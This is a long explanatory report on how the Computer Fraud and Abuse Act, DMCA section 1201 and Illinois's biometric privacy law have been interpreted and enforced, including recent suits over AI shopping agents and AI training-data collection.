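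A judge sentenced Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, to 18 months for looking up a licence plate for money. Much of the argument in the Supreme Court concerned the word "so" in the Act's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government said that "so" covered the circumstances, which meant that an officer entitled to look up plates for police work was not entitled to do it for a bribe. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took "so" to mean by using a computer that one is allowed to use, which made Van Buren entitled to the record whatever his reason for wanting it.

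Thomas, joined by Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought an ordinary reader would side with the government. He relied on property law, which punishes people who go beyond what an owner agreed to. The ABA Journal quotes his comparison with a valet, who may park a customer's car but "cannot take it for a joyride". The analogy fits Van Buren and the Social Security employee who looked up former girlfriends. It fits less well when someone breaks a website's terms, which most visitors have never read.

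Writing for the majority, Barrett also addressed prosecutors' restraint. She quoted the department's 2014 charging policy, under which prosecution for breaking a website's terms "may not be warranted". She observed that the policy did not prohibit such prosecutions, so the worry about them was far from hypothetical. In the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Kerr described the new test as "gates up or down", under which a person breaks the law by passing a gate that is down. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can lower a gate or only technology can.

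### Who ends up in court

We can learn little about typical prosecutions from famous cases like these. In *Cybercrime Litigation* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, a lawyer and computer scientist, studied ordinary cases by searching two legal databases and the Justice Department's announcements for filings under the act from 2012. He found 325 civil pleadings and criminal charges against 133 people.

| | Civil filings | Criminal defendants |
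|---|---|---|
| Defendant was an employee, consultant or contractor | 50% | 48% |
| Case arose from a business or employment relationship | 73% | 57% |
| Defendant was a stranger or unidentified | 12% | 33% |
| Defendant got round a technical protection | 30% | 51% |

Even the last row overstates hacking, because about half of the people in it, in both columns, had only used someone else's password. Roughly a quarter of the criminal defendants had got round a protection by some other means.

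Most of the civil cases were disputes between companies and people who had left them, often for a competitor. In one of the worse cases, Dyanne Deuel, a manager at a chain of surgical clinics, sued her employer, alleging that doctors had covered up malpractice that contributed to a patient's death. The employer then sued her under the act for opening the patient's electronic chart.

The most common kind of criminal case involved a low-level government employee who misused data. Mayer found 21 defendants who had valid access to a government computer system and misused it, and 12 of them worked in law enforcement. Van Buren was therefore a fairly ordinary defendant. Mayer also found that prosecutors rarely charged ordinary consumers, journalists or security researchers, so almost none of the cases matched critics' expectation that people would be prosecuted for reading the news at work. About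 half the cases also did not fit the view of some supporters that the act was a law for catching hackers.

The sentences were also lighter than the maximums suggest. Most people convicted under the act received no prison time, though the prison terms that were imposed were about three times as long as a decade earlier. Prosecutors usually charged only one offence under the act, but they often chose the one with the heavier penalty over the one that best fitted the facts, so their restraint was limited.

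Prosecutions under the Act levelled off in the mid-2000s, while the number of civil rulings by trial courts grew more than tenfold between 2002 and 2012. Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs were relying on the same statutory text, so the difference probably comes from what each had to gain and how many cases each had the resources to bring.

Mayer is an open critic of the act and took part in the Swartz and Auernheimer litigation, but he published the data for others to check. A bigger limitation is that charging documents leave out the violations that prosecutors ignored. The sample also relies partly on the department's publicity, which presumably favours serious crimes, so the true share of hacking may have been lower.

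### The 2022 charging policy

In 2015 a Justice Department official told the Senate that the department had no interest in prosecuting harmless acts such as checking baseball scores at work. The same official called the court rulings that narrowed the act "unfortunate". Mayer later suggested that the department turn its informal assurances into a written policy.

In May 2022, a year after Van Buren's case, the Department of Justice issued a written policy that for the first time directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The policy also listed conduct that would not justify charges by itself, including embellishing a dating profile, checking sports scores at work and creating fictional accounts on hiring websites. These examples match those of Kozinski, EFF and Sandvig almost word for word. Critics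 had used them to argue for a narrower law, and the department adopted them to describe its own restraint.

*Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* (Marañon, 2022) quotes Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco as saying that the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith security research. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* likewise describes the revised charging policy as making a longstanding informal position official.

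Prosecutors have not always shown restraint toward people who expose security flaws. In 2002 federal prosecutors in Texas charged Stefan Puffer, who had shown a county official and a reporter that the county court's wireless network was open to intruders. A jury acquitted him in about fifteen minutes. Federal prosecutors in California charged Bret McDanel, who had emailed the customers of his former employer, a messaging company, about a security flaw that it had not fixed. They argued that revealing the flaw had damaged the company's system, and a judge convicted him. On appeal the government admitted that its theory was wrong, but McDanel had already served his sixteen-month sentence.

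Auernheimer's case is harder to classify. He exposed a real flaw without breaking through any barrier, but he took the addresses to the press, and prosecutors produced chat logs in which he and Spitler discussed ways to profit. He would probably fail the department's definition. This shows a weakness in Monaco's claim, because prosecutors decide who acted in good faith, and by their account anyone they charge did not. Still, three cases in about a decade is few, and Mayer's data also suggest that such prosecutions are uncommon. A supporter who predicted in 1986 that prosecutors would rarely trouble researchers would have been right, although McDanel was prosecuted.

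The policy also leaves much of the act's reach in place. EFF objected in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that it does nothing about civil suits against researchers and journalists, or about state hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal one. Mayer describes a Florida middle-school pupil who logged into a teacher's computer and changed the desktop picture. The local sheriff's department charged him with a state felony that carries up to five years in prison for an adult. State laws can also raise federal penalties, because a minor federal offence becomes a felony if the person committed it to further a violation of state law. Prosecutors used New Jersey's hacking law this way against Auernheimer.

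Another law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, expressed doubt about how much the policy would change what prosecutors do. A later attorney general can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Mayer had proposed as a model a 2013 memo that left most marijuana cases to the states, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions cancelled that memo in January 2018. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a new administration could in principle prosecute someone for research done under the old policy.

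### Scrapers and AI agents

Companies that sue under the act are not bound by a charging policy, and since 2016 their lawsuits have raised the most contested questions about its wording. Several of these questions concern scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, which was also at issue in the rulings that alarmed Kerr in 2003.

In a 2016 case, Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay off its site, but the company kept using the accounts of Facebook users who had given it their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the Ninth Circuit's ruling that a site's owner can withdraw an outsider's permission, and that anyone who keeps using the site after a cease-and-desist letter is acting without authorization. A lawyer's letter could therefore turn lawful visits into violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

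The same court later refused to extend this to public pages. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which workers might leave their jobs. LinkedIn sent a letter invoking the act, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019, and again in April 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of Van Buren's case. It reasoned that a page open to everyone has no access restriction to violate. But the trial court still found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ, by then out of business, accepted a $500,000 judgment. Kerr had recommended contract law to Congress as an alternative to the hacking statute for disputes like this, and here it left hiQ liable while keeping the dispute out of criminal law.

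AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, have raised the question again. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity it would not allow this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the act and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site. The appeals court soon let the assistant back on while it considered the case.

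On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction against Perplexity's AI agents. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers," not Perplexity. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed this as a technically sensible reading. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

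The decision concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon's suit can continue. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court considered who was accessing the site, not whether that party had permission. The ruling would do little to help a company whose own machines visit a website after the owner has told it to stop, and that company would still face the Power Ventures decision.

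## The DMCA's ban on circumvention and the courts that narrowed it

Supporters of a broadly worded law often tell critics that judges will prevent absurd applications. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 is a good test of that claim. Private companies can sue under it, so no official could promise restraint for everyone who might enforce it, and a law professor published detailed warnings about it when it was only months old.

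### What section 1201 forbids

Two 1996 treaties required member countries to protect the technical measures that authors use to guard their works. Film studios, record labels and software companies also feared that the internet would let anyone distribute perfect copies for almost nothing. Congress responded by banning "circumvention", which means getting past a digital lock without the copyright owner's permission.

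The ban treats two types of lock differently. An access control keeps people from opening a work, as the encryption on a DVD does for anyone without an approved player. A copy control lets people see or hear the work but stops them from copying it or exercising another of the copyright owner's rights.

| Type of lock | Breaking it | Making or distributing a tool to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
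| Copy control | Not forbidden | Forbidden |

Congress left this gap for the sake of fair use, the rule in copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting. The gap is smaller than it looks, because few people can break a lock without a tool and the law bans selling one. A single lock can also control both access and copying. Someone who buys a film online, for example, can usually play it only in an approved program that also prevents copying. Asay explains in *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions* that some courts have held that this customer paid for access to the locked film and not to the file inside. On that view, breaking the lock is illegal.

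Even a weak lock qualifies if, in normal use, it requires some information or process that the owner has authorised. Courts have accepted ordinary login details as enough.

The law has exemptions for security testing, encryption research and making programs work together, among others, but each has narrow conditions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can add temporary exemptions for people whom the ban prevents from making lawful uses of works. These lapse unless the Librarian renews them, and they cover only the act of breaking an access control. The Librarian can let a film professor unlock a DVD, for example, but can't let anyone sell the professor a program that does it.

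A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each violation without proving any loss. Someone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit can go to prison for up to five years on a first offence.

Senator John Ashcroft and Representatives Rick Boucher and Tom Campbell proposed a narrower ban, which would have punished circumvention only when it was meant to infringe copyright or help someone else do so. According to the Library Copyright Alliance, which represents American libraries, Congress instead kept the Clinton administration's broad ban and attached exceptions to it. The section grew from a single 75-word sentence in the administration's first proposal, in 1995, to 4,032 words in its final version.

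### Samuelson's two predictions

Samuelson (1999), in *Intellectual Property and the Digital Economy*, described legitimate cases of breaking a digital lock that appeared to be illegal because no exemption covered them. An employee might give a reporter an encrypted disk with evidence of a chemical spill that a company was hiding. A firm might want to test a manufacturer's claim that a computer was secure before paying millions for it. A copyright owner might suspect that an encrypted file contained a stolen copy of its own work and have no way to check without opening it.

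Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the ban on tools mattered more in practice. Congress had said fair use would survive, but a strict reading forbade the tools most people would need for it. She also predicted "strike suits", in which a copyright owner with a weak claim sues a technology company, hoping for a settlement. The owner would not have to show that anyone had copied anything illegally. Sony had already sued Connectix, whose software let people play PlayStation games on Apple computers, without alleging that any customer had pirated a game.

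Samuelson anticipated the reply that copyright owners would generally leave legitimate users alone. She answered that some owners would have good reason to sue, and that the criminal penalties put honest people at unnecessary risk. But she didn't expect judges to apply her worst-case reading of the text. She wrote that courts "probably will" find ways to reach just results in such cases, perhaps by stretching an exemption or by deciding that the plaintiff had suffered too little harm. She wanted Congress to add a general exemption for legitimate purposes so that judges would not need such workarounds.

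### DeCSS, Felten and Sklyarov

The first major ruling did not match her forecast about judges. Eight film studios sued 2600, a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs, on its website. The magazine had not written the program, and the studios did not accuse it of copying films. In 2000 a federal judge in New York barred 2600 from publishing the program or even linking to it. He held that fair use was no defence, because Congress would have said so if it had wanted it to be one. The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001.

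In September 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat the watermarks it planned to use on digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his team succeeded, but when they prepared to present their results at a conference, the group threatened them with liability under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper. Felten then sued for a declaration that the research was lawful. The recording industry replied that it no longer objected, and the Justice Department argued that the law plainly allowed his work because he had built his tools for research, not to break into anything. After filing the suit, the researchers presented part of their work at another conference. The court then dismissed the case because there was no longer a dispute, so other scientists still had no decision they could rely on.

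Federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in July 2001 in Las Vegas, where he had come to speak at a hacker conference. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that let owners of Adobe e-books convert them to ordinary PDF files without the publishers' restrictions. His work was legal in Russia, where he had done it, and prosecutors never accused him of infringing a copyright. He spent several weeks in jail and five months in the United States before they let him go home. They then prosecuted ElcomSoft, and a jury acquitted the company in December 2002. The scoring used here counts a failed prosecution as a warning that did not come true, even though this one kept Sklyarov from going home for months.

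### Garage doors and printer cartridges

The next cases had little to do with piracy. Lexmark's printers checked a chip on each toner cartridge and refused cartridges that failed. Static Control sold chips that passed the check, which let rival cartridges work. Lexmark argued that its check controlled access to the copyrighted software inside the printer. A federal court in Kentucky agreed in 2003 and ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips.

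Chamberlain made garage door openers that changed their radio signal with every use, and Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain claimed that the changing signal protected the software in the opener. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled for Skylink. It held that the DMCA bans only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright protects. People who bought the opener were entitled to use its software, so a remote that helped them do so did not threaten Chamberlain's copyright. The court noted that under Chamberlain's reading, any manufacturer could add one copyrighted sentence to a product, put a trivial lock on that sentence, and stop customers from using competitors' parts.

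The Sixth Circuit cancelled the order against Static Control later that year for a different reason. Anyone who owned a Lexmark printer could read the software straight from its memory, so the cartridge check did not "effectively" control access. The court compared the check to locking one door of a house and leaving another unlocked.

In 2005 the Federal Circuit went further, in a case about tape storage machines. Storage Technology had put a password on its maintenance software, and an independent repair company bypassed it to read the error messages. The court thought the DMCA claim was unlikely to succeed because restarting a machine copied the software into memory whether or not anyone had bypassed the password.

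These are narrowing interpretations of the kind Samuelson expected, and the judges used the same type of extreme example that Kozinski later used against the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the two appeals courts left different gaps. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, a company could gain the ban's protection by encrypting the software itself. The Federal Circuit's test protects tools with only lawful uses. Calandrillo and Davison (2008), in *The Dangers of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, point out that a tool with many lawful uses and one infringing use apparently remains illegal, which would include almost anything that copies DVDs. Static Control also waited more than a year and a half to win.

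### The Ninth Circuit's answer and Asay's count

In December 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected the Federal Circuit's approach. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, the game's maker, used software called Warden to detect and block such programs. The court found that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held that MDY had violated section 1201 by selling a tool that got past Warden, which controlled access to parts of the game on Blizzard's servers. The judges said they understood the policy behind the Federal Circuit's ruling but could not reconcile the ruling with the statute's text.

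The Ninth Circuit's view carries great weight in American copyright law because the court covers Hollywood and Silicon Valley. In 2024 Asay, a law professor, measured its influence by collecting every opinion he could find that applied section 1201 between late 1998 and early 2022. His search returned 337 cases, but many only mentioned the law, which left 209 opinions. About sixty of these were published, and seventeen came from appeals courts. By comparison, courts issued 347 opinions on fair use between 1998 and early 2017, 74 of them from appeals courts.

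Nearly half of the section 1201 opinions came from the Ninth Circuit and its trial courts, where plaintiffs won about 81 percent of the time. Elsewhere the two sides won about equally often. Asay attributes the gap largely to the Ninth Circuit's refusal to require any link to infringement. That is plausible, but companies can often choose where to sue, and West Coast software businesses may bring better cases.

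Of the opinions, 97 concerned software and 57 concerned films and television. About half of the film and television opinions involved one company, the satellite broadcaster Dish Network. Music, which had dominated the debate before the law passed, appeared in only two opinions overall. Asay thinks software leads because so many products contain it, which gives manufacturers a chance to use the law against competitors. This supports the critics' view of where the law would spread. But he found that the total stayed low, at about nine opinions a year, and that the surge in lawsuits some people expected after rulings like the Ninth Circuit's never came.

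The statutory exemptions almost never appeared in the opinions. Asay concludes that Congress wrote them too narrowly to be useful. Another explanation is that copyright owners don't sue people whom an exemption clearly covers, and we can't tell from the opinions alone which is right.

He also found a group of defendants who rarely appeared in Samuelson's examples, which mostly involved firms, researchers and a reporter. More than 22 percent of the opinions concerned requests for default judgment, made when a defendant does not contest the claim, compared with about 5 percent in other copyright litigation. Most of these defendants were individuals. Because the law sets damages for each violation, judges sometimes awarded tens of millions of dollars against people who had not defended themselves.

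### Threats that no court recorded

Settled cases rarely produce judicial opinions, and a lawyer's letter leaves no public record unless the recipient discloses it. *Unintended Consequences* (von Lohmann, 2010), compiled for EFF, lists many such disputes. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened researchers who had published a flaw in its operating system. In 2003 a company threatened to sue Alex Halderman, a graduate student, after he reported that holding down the shift key defeated its CD protection. In 2009 Texas Instruments threatened three bloggers who had written about installing other software on its calculators.

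All three companies backed down or took no further action once the public or EFF responded. Sony, which had ordered a hobbyist to take down programs that taught its robot dog to dance, also backed down within a month, when customers threatened a boycott. This is some evidence for the charitable reading, because bad publicity restrained companies that the law did not, though the people it protected were those willing to complain publicly.

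Others gave up lawful work before anyone threatened them. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson found a serious flaw in Intel's video encryption but did not publish it, because he often travelled to the United States. The publisher Wiley dropped a book about security flaws in Microsoft's Xbox, though its author eventually found another publisher. Halderman discovered that copy protection on Sony BMG's CDs left listeners' computers open to attack, but delayed disclosing it for several weeks while he consulted lawyers. In October 2002 even Richard Clarke, the White House's head of cyber security, said the law had had a "potential chilling effect on vulnerability research".

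Before studying which websites commercial filtering programs blocked, the researcher Benjamin Edelman asked a court to rule that the work would be legal. The court dismissed his case because he had not yet done the research and exposed himself to a lawsuit. Fifteen years later Christian Sandvig persuaded a judge to hear a similar request about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Where courts refuse such requests, only people willing to risk liability can get a court to narrow a broad law.

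The rulemaking helped some researchers, but unreliably. Seth Finkelstein, who also studied filtering programs, obtained an exemption in 2000 and again in 2003, but the Librarian did not renew it in 2006. The Librarian refused a request to exempt research on the security of CD protection in 2003, then granted a similar exemption in 2006, a year after the Sony BMG scandal. A general exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015.

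Section 512, a different part of the DMCA, produces millions of threats. It protects websites from liability for what their users upload if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends a notice. The obvious danger was that sites would remove lawful material, since complying is easy and refusing risks a lawsuit. Platforms later faced similar incentives under other laws. Under section 512, wrongful removals soon became common. Seltzer describes how YouTube took down videos from John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign after television networks complained about news clips lasting less than ten seconds. A 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues, cited by EFF (2020), found that about 4 percent of the automated notices it sampled targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and that more than a quarter raised other doubts. Band (2020), testifying to Congress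 for libraries, noted that the Copyright Office regarded abuse of the system as a serious problem. A post on a University of Akron blog objected that such research ignores whether the system stops piracy. That is a fair point about the law's overall value, but it doesn't show that mistaken removals were rare.

### Four verdicts on the warnings

Twelve years after the DMCA passed, EFF concluded in its list that companies had used the law against scientists, consumers and legitimate competitors instead of the pirates Congress had in mind. The list establishes that these things happened, but it can't show how common they were, because EFF was campaigning against the law and collected only bad examples.

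*Still "Bad"*, an essay by the computer scientist Lee Hollaar for the Institute for Policy Innovation, a free-market think tank, argued the opposite, that "none of the dire predictions" had come to pass. His evidence was EFF's own list, which had 18 episodes for the first three years, or six a year, and about four and a half a year by the sixth and seventh years. In an earlier essay for the institute, *Mountains Out of Molehills*, he argued that technologists who believe the worst about a law lose their influence over it.

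Hollaar's count is a useful check on EFF, but it doesn't justify the word "none". The decline is small, and public disputes would also fall if researchers had learned to avoid the subject. He discounted half of one year's episodes because nobody had threatened the people concerned, but a chilling effect consists of such cases. Timothy Lee, who had criticized the law in a Cato Institute paper, complained in the Technology Liberation Front's *A Silly Critique of My DMCA Paper* (2007) that Hollaar had dismissed the paper in a sentence without answering its arguments.

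Calandrillo and Davison took a middle position. They thought early rulings had justified the experts' fears but later ones had reduced many of the dangers. They still wanted Congress to protect fair use, because courts had not extended it to people who make circumvention tools.

Tim Armstrong, a law professor, was more optimistic in a blog post of August 2010. As quoted in Techdirt's *Yes, The DMCA Is Still Quite Controversial*, he wrote that the early predictions had "appeared to be fully justified", but that since about 2001 almost every development had favoured users over copyright owners. Madisonian's *The DMCA as Normal Science?* quotes two of his reasons: the Fifth and Federal Circuits now in effect required proof of infringement, and the Librarian had just allowed nearly all noncommercial users to unlock DVDs for short excerpts. Armstrong wondered whether the law's "sharp edges" had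 worn away. Techdirt replied that the law still made harmless activities illegal.

Two court actions soon weakened Armstrong's summary. In September 2010 the Fifth Circuit withdrew its opinion and decided the case on narrower grounds, and in December the Ninth Circuit ruled against MDY. The summary still describes one set of warnings well. Critics had said that manufacturers would use the law to block competing products, and they did, until courts in some regions stopped them. On fair use, by contrast, courts adopted the strict reading in the DeCSS case, and no appeals court has since legalised a general tool for copying DVDs. Scientists got most of their relief from embarrassed companies and the Librarian of Congress rather than from judges.

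### Suits over AI training data

Since 2025 the old disagreement about access and copying has mattered to companies that train AI models. Chambers and Partners (2026) reports that by May 2026 plaintiffs had filed more than twenty suits under section 1201 over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. YouTube lets anyone watch its videos but uses a "rolling cipher", a changing code that a program must solve before it can fetch the underlying file. An AI company that got past the cipher broke the law if the cipher is an access control, but if it is only a copy control, getting past it was legal, though copying the video might still infringe copyright.

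Section 1201 appeals to these plaintiffs for two reasons. First, courts such as the Ninth Circuit do not require infringement in a circumvention case, so a claim could succeed even if the training is fair use, as two federal judges in California ruled in the cases before them in June 2025. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3Productions, sued Nvidia in December 2025 and other AI developers soon afterwards. In its August 2026 brief against OpenAI, the company insists that its claims are for circumvention, not infringement (Ted Entertainment, 2026). Second, damages start at $200 per violation, so unlawfully unlocking a million videos would cost at least $200 million.

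The first rulings differed. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's circumvention claim, which alleged that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt file, a file that asks automated programs to stay away from parts of a website. He said such a file no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign does. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes this as the first decision on the question in an AI copyright case.

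Plaintiffs have done better with the rolling cipher. In April 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony Music pursue its claim against Udio, an AI music generator. Internet Cases explains that he held Sony had plausibly described an access control, and that classifying the cipher would require more evidence. In August another judge allowed record labels to add a similar claim against Udio's competitor Suno, which had argued that the cipher only inhibits copying, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026). Judges at this stage assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so neither ruling means that the company broke the law. The record industry, which had barely used section 1201 in court for two decades, is now among its most active users.

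Reddit has sued SerpApi, which collects search results automatically, for getting past SearchGuard, the system Google uses to block such collection. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let the main claim continue. The Federal and Ninth Circuits disagree on whether a plaintiff must show a link to infringement, but the court didn't choose between them because it thought Reddit had shown one anyway. The court dismissed a separate claim about copy controls because SearchGuard blocks access but doesn't limit what people do with the content afterwards.

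Critics in 1999 did not foresee suits over AI training, though the strike suits Samuelson described, in which a copyright owner sues the maker of a new technology without proving infringement, come fairly close. Mass copying by commercial firms also resembles what Congress feared much more than a garage door remote does. But the same argument also works against individuals. In January 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California allowed a claim against a YouTuber accused of downloading another creator's clips for commentary. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* notes that the judge treated YouTube's cipher as an access control even though anyone could watch the videos.

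An appeal that could settle the point has been before the Second Circuit, which covers New York, since 2022. Yout, whose software saves YouTube videos and audio, sued for a ruling that its product is legal. The trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning in part that YouTube has no download button and that its terms of service forbid downloading. As of May 2026 the appeals court had not decided the case.

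## Illinois's biometric privacy law and the power of private plaintiffs

Both companies and federal prosecutors can bring cases under section 1201 of the DMCA. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, only the people whose data a company has mishandled can sue, so no official can promise to enforce it with restraint.

The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand, or face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, anyone "aggrieved" by a violation may sue. A winning plaintiff can recover "for each violation" $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, plus legal fees. A plaintiff who proves a larger loss can recover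 that amount instead.

### Nine quiet years

Lawmakers wrote the act with shops in mind. Its opening findings, reproduced in Justia's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2022), mention companies testing finger-scan payments at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Pay By Touch, which ran such a system in Illinois stores, had recently gone bankrupt, and its customers did not know what would happen to their fingerprints. The bill met little opposition, and no prominent critic seems to have warned that its damages clause could ruin an ordinary employer.

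For years almost nobody sued under the act. The first well-known class actions came in 2015, against Facebook and the photo company Shutterfly, over software that recognised faces in pictures. In December 2016 L.A. Tan, a chain of tanning salons, agreed to pay $1.5 million to customers whose fingerprints it had scanned. By then many employers had also bought fingerprint time clocks, which stop workers from clocking in for each other, and many had never asked workers to sign a release. Legal Newsline reports that the law firm Duane Morris counted 57 suits under the act in 2017, and that the number rose almost every year, to 427 in 2024.

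The act's wording was the same in 2017 as in 2008, but lawyers had learned that they could make money by suing under it. Anyone comparing predictions about the act with its enforcement in 2014 would have found nothing to report. By 2018, the same comparison would have counted the suits against employers over time clocks as unforeseen, since neither side had said much about time clocks in 2008.

### Suing without an injury

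In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her fourteen-year-old son Alexander a season pass to a Six Flags amusement park north of Chicago. When he went there on a school trip, the park scanned his thumb. His mother later asked for the paperwork, and he told her that the park did "it all by fingerprint now". She sued on his behalf but did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the thumbprint.

Six Flags argued that someone who has suffered no harm is not "aggrieved", and a state appeals court agreed. The Internet Association (2018), a trade group for technology companies, made the same argument in a brief to the Illinois Supreme Court. If the court had accepted it, most of the later suits would have failed.

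In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), the court unanimously rejected the argument that plaintiffs must show actual damage. Illinois's consumer fraud law expressly requires private plaintiffs to show it, while the state's AIDS confidentiality law lets any "aggrieved" person sue without doing so. The biometric act uses the wording of the AIDS law. The judges also reasoned that a lawsuit after a theft would come too late, because nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint, and that the act provides no other means of enforcement. They added that compliance "should not be difficult".

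The ruling is a reasonable reading of the act, and probably close to what its drafters wanted. Several civil liberties groups had argued for it, and a lawyer for some of them called it "a clear win for consumer privacy" on a blog run by the consumer group Public Citizen. But after the ruling, lawyers could sue a company for scanning fingerprints without signed consent forms, even if no one had been hurt. Six Flags settled for $36 million in 2021.

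### BNSF, White Castle and the price of a scan

Truck drivers entering BNSF Railway's yards in Illinois had to scan their fingers at the gate. One driver, Richard Rogers, sued on behalf of them all, and in October 2022 a federal jury in Chicago delivered the first verdict under the act. It found 45,600 intentional or reckless violations, one for each driver. The judge awarded $5,000 for each violation, a total of $228 million, although there was no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Rogers's lawyers had asked the judge to count three violations per driver, or 136,800, which would have raised the total to $684 million.

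A case against the hamburger chain White Castle then raised the question of how to count violations. Latrina Cothron, a manager, scanned her finger to use a work computer and see her pay stubs. White Castle argued that she had sued too late, because any violation had happened once, with her first scan after the act took effect in 2008. Cothron argued that every scan was a new violation, so she could still sue over the recent ones. If White Castle lost this argument, it might also owe damages for each scan.

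In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against White Castle, holding that a separate claim arises each time a company scans someone's finger, or sends the scan to an outsider, without consent. The vote was four to three, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). White Castle estimated that the ruling could cost it more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million for each of 9,500 current and former workers.

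To see how damages can grow, suppose a company with 200 employees uses a fingerprint clock without signed releases. Each employee scans four times a day, 250 days a year, for the five years a plaintiff can sue over, and nobody leaves or joins. That makes a million scans.

| | One violation per scan | One violation per person |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| If negligent, at $1,000 each | $1 billion | $200,000 |
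| If reckless, at $5,000 each | $5 billion | $1 million |

If the clock also sends each scan to a payroll company, these figures double. Even a careful employer could owe a large sum. Justice David Overstreet, who dissented, described a firm that gets 95 of its 100 workers to sign in advance. If the other five use the clock for one week before signing, the firm could owe $100,000.

The majority knew about these consequences. According to the Federalist Society's *Biometric Privacy Ruling at Illinois Supreme Court Could Cost White Castle Billions*, it answered that courts must apply clear words even if the results are "harsh, unjust, absurd, or unwise". It considered the clause about collecting data clear, because a company collects a fingerprint every time it scans one. It left complaints about the size of the damages to the legislature and invited lawmakers to clarify what they had meant.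 Because the act provides that a winner "may" recover damages, the majority also thought that a trial judge could probably award less, and so deter a company without destroying it.

Overstreet thought this was the wrong way to read a statute. When the court refused to reconsider in July 2023, he wrote a second dissent, which the Washington Legal Foundation published as *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). He said the majority had to assume that lawmakers deliberately created a "statutory landmine" for the state's own businesses. He also complained that the majority gave trial judges no standard for choosing a smaller sum.

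Two years earlier, in Van Buren's case, the U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned much more like Overstreet, treating the absurd results of the government's reading as evidence against it. Supporters of a broadly worded law can't assume that a court will do the same. The Illinois judges were interpreting a civil law and expected that the legislature could fix it fairly quickly.

No court is known to have ordered a company to pay anything close to the billions that White Castle faced. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, a little under $1,000 per worker before legal fees. In the only known verdict, against BNSF, the trial judge cancelled the $228 million award in June 2023 because, if damages were discretionary, as the state supreme court had suggested in White Castle's case, BNSF was entitled to have a jury set the amount. BNSF settled before a second trial for $75 million, about a third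 of the original award. But the threat of billions in damages helps plaintiffs in settlement talks, and Overstreet cited a report that filings in the state's trial courts rose by 65 percent in the two months after the White Castle ruling.

### What the legislature changed

Lawmakers accepted the court's invitation in 2024. Under an amendment that took effect that August, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also allows electronic signatures, which makes it easier to get releases. The companies' warning about damages per scan therefore came true, but lawmakers limited those damages about eighteen months after the ruling.

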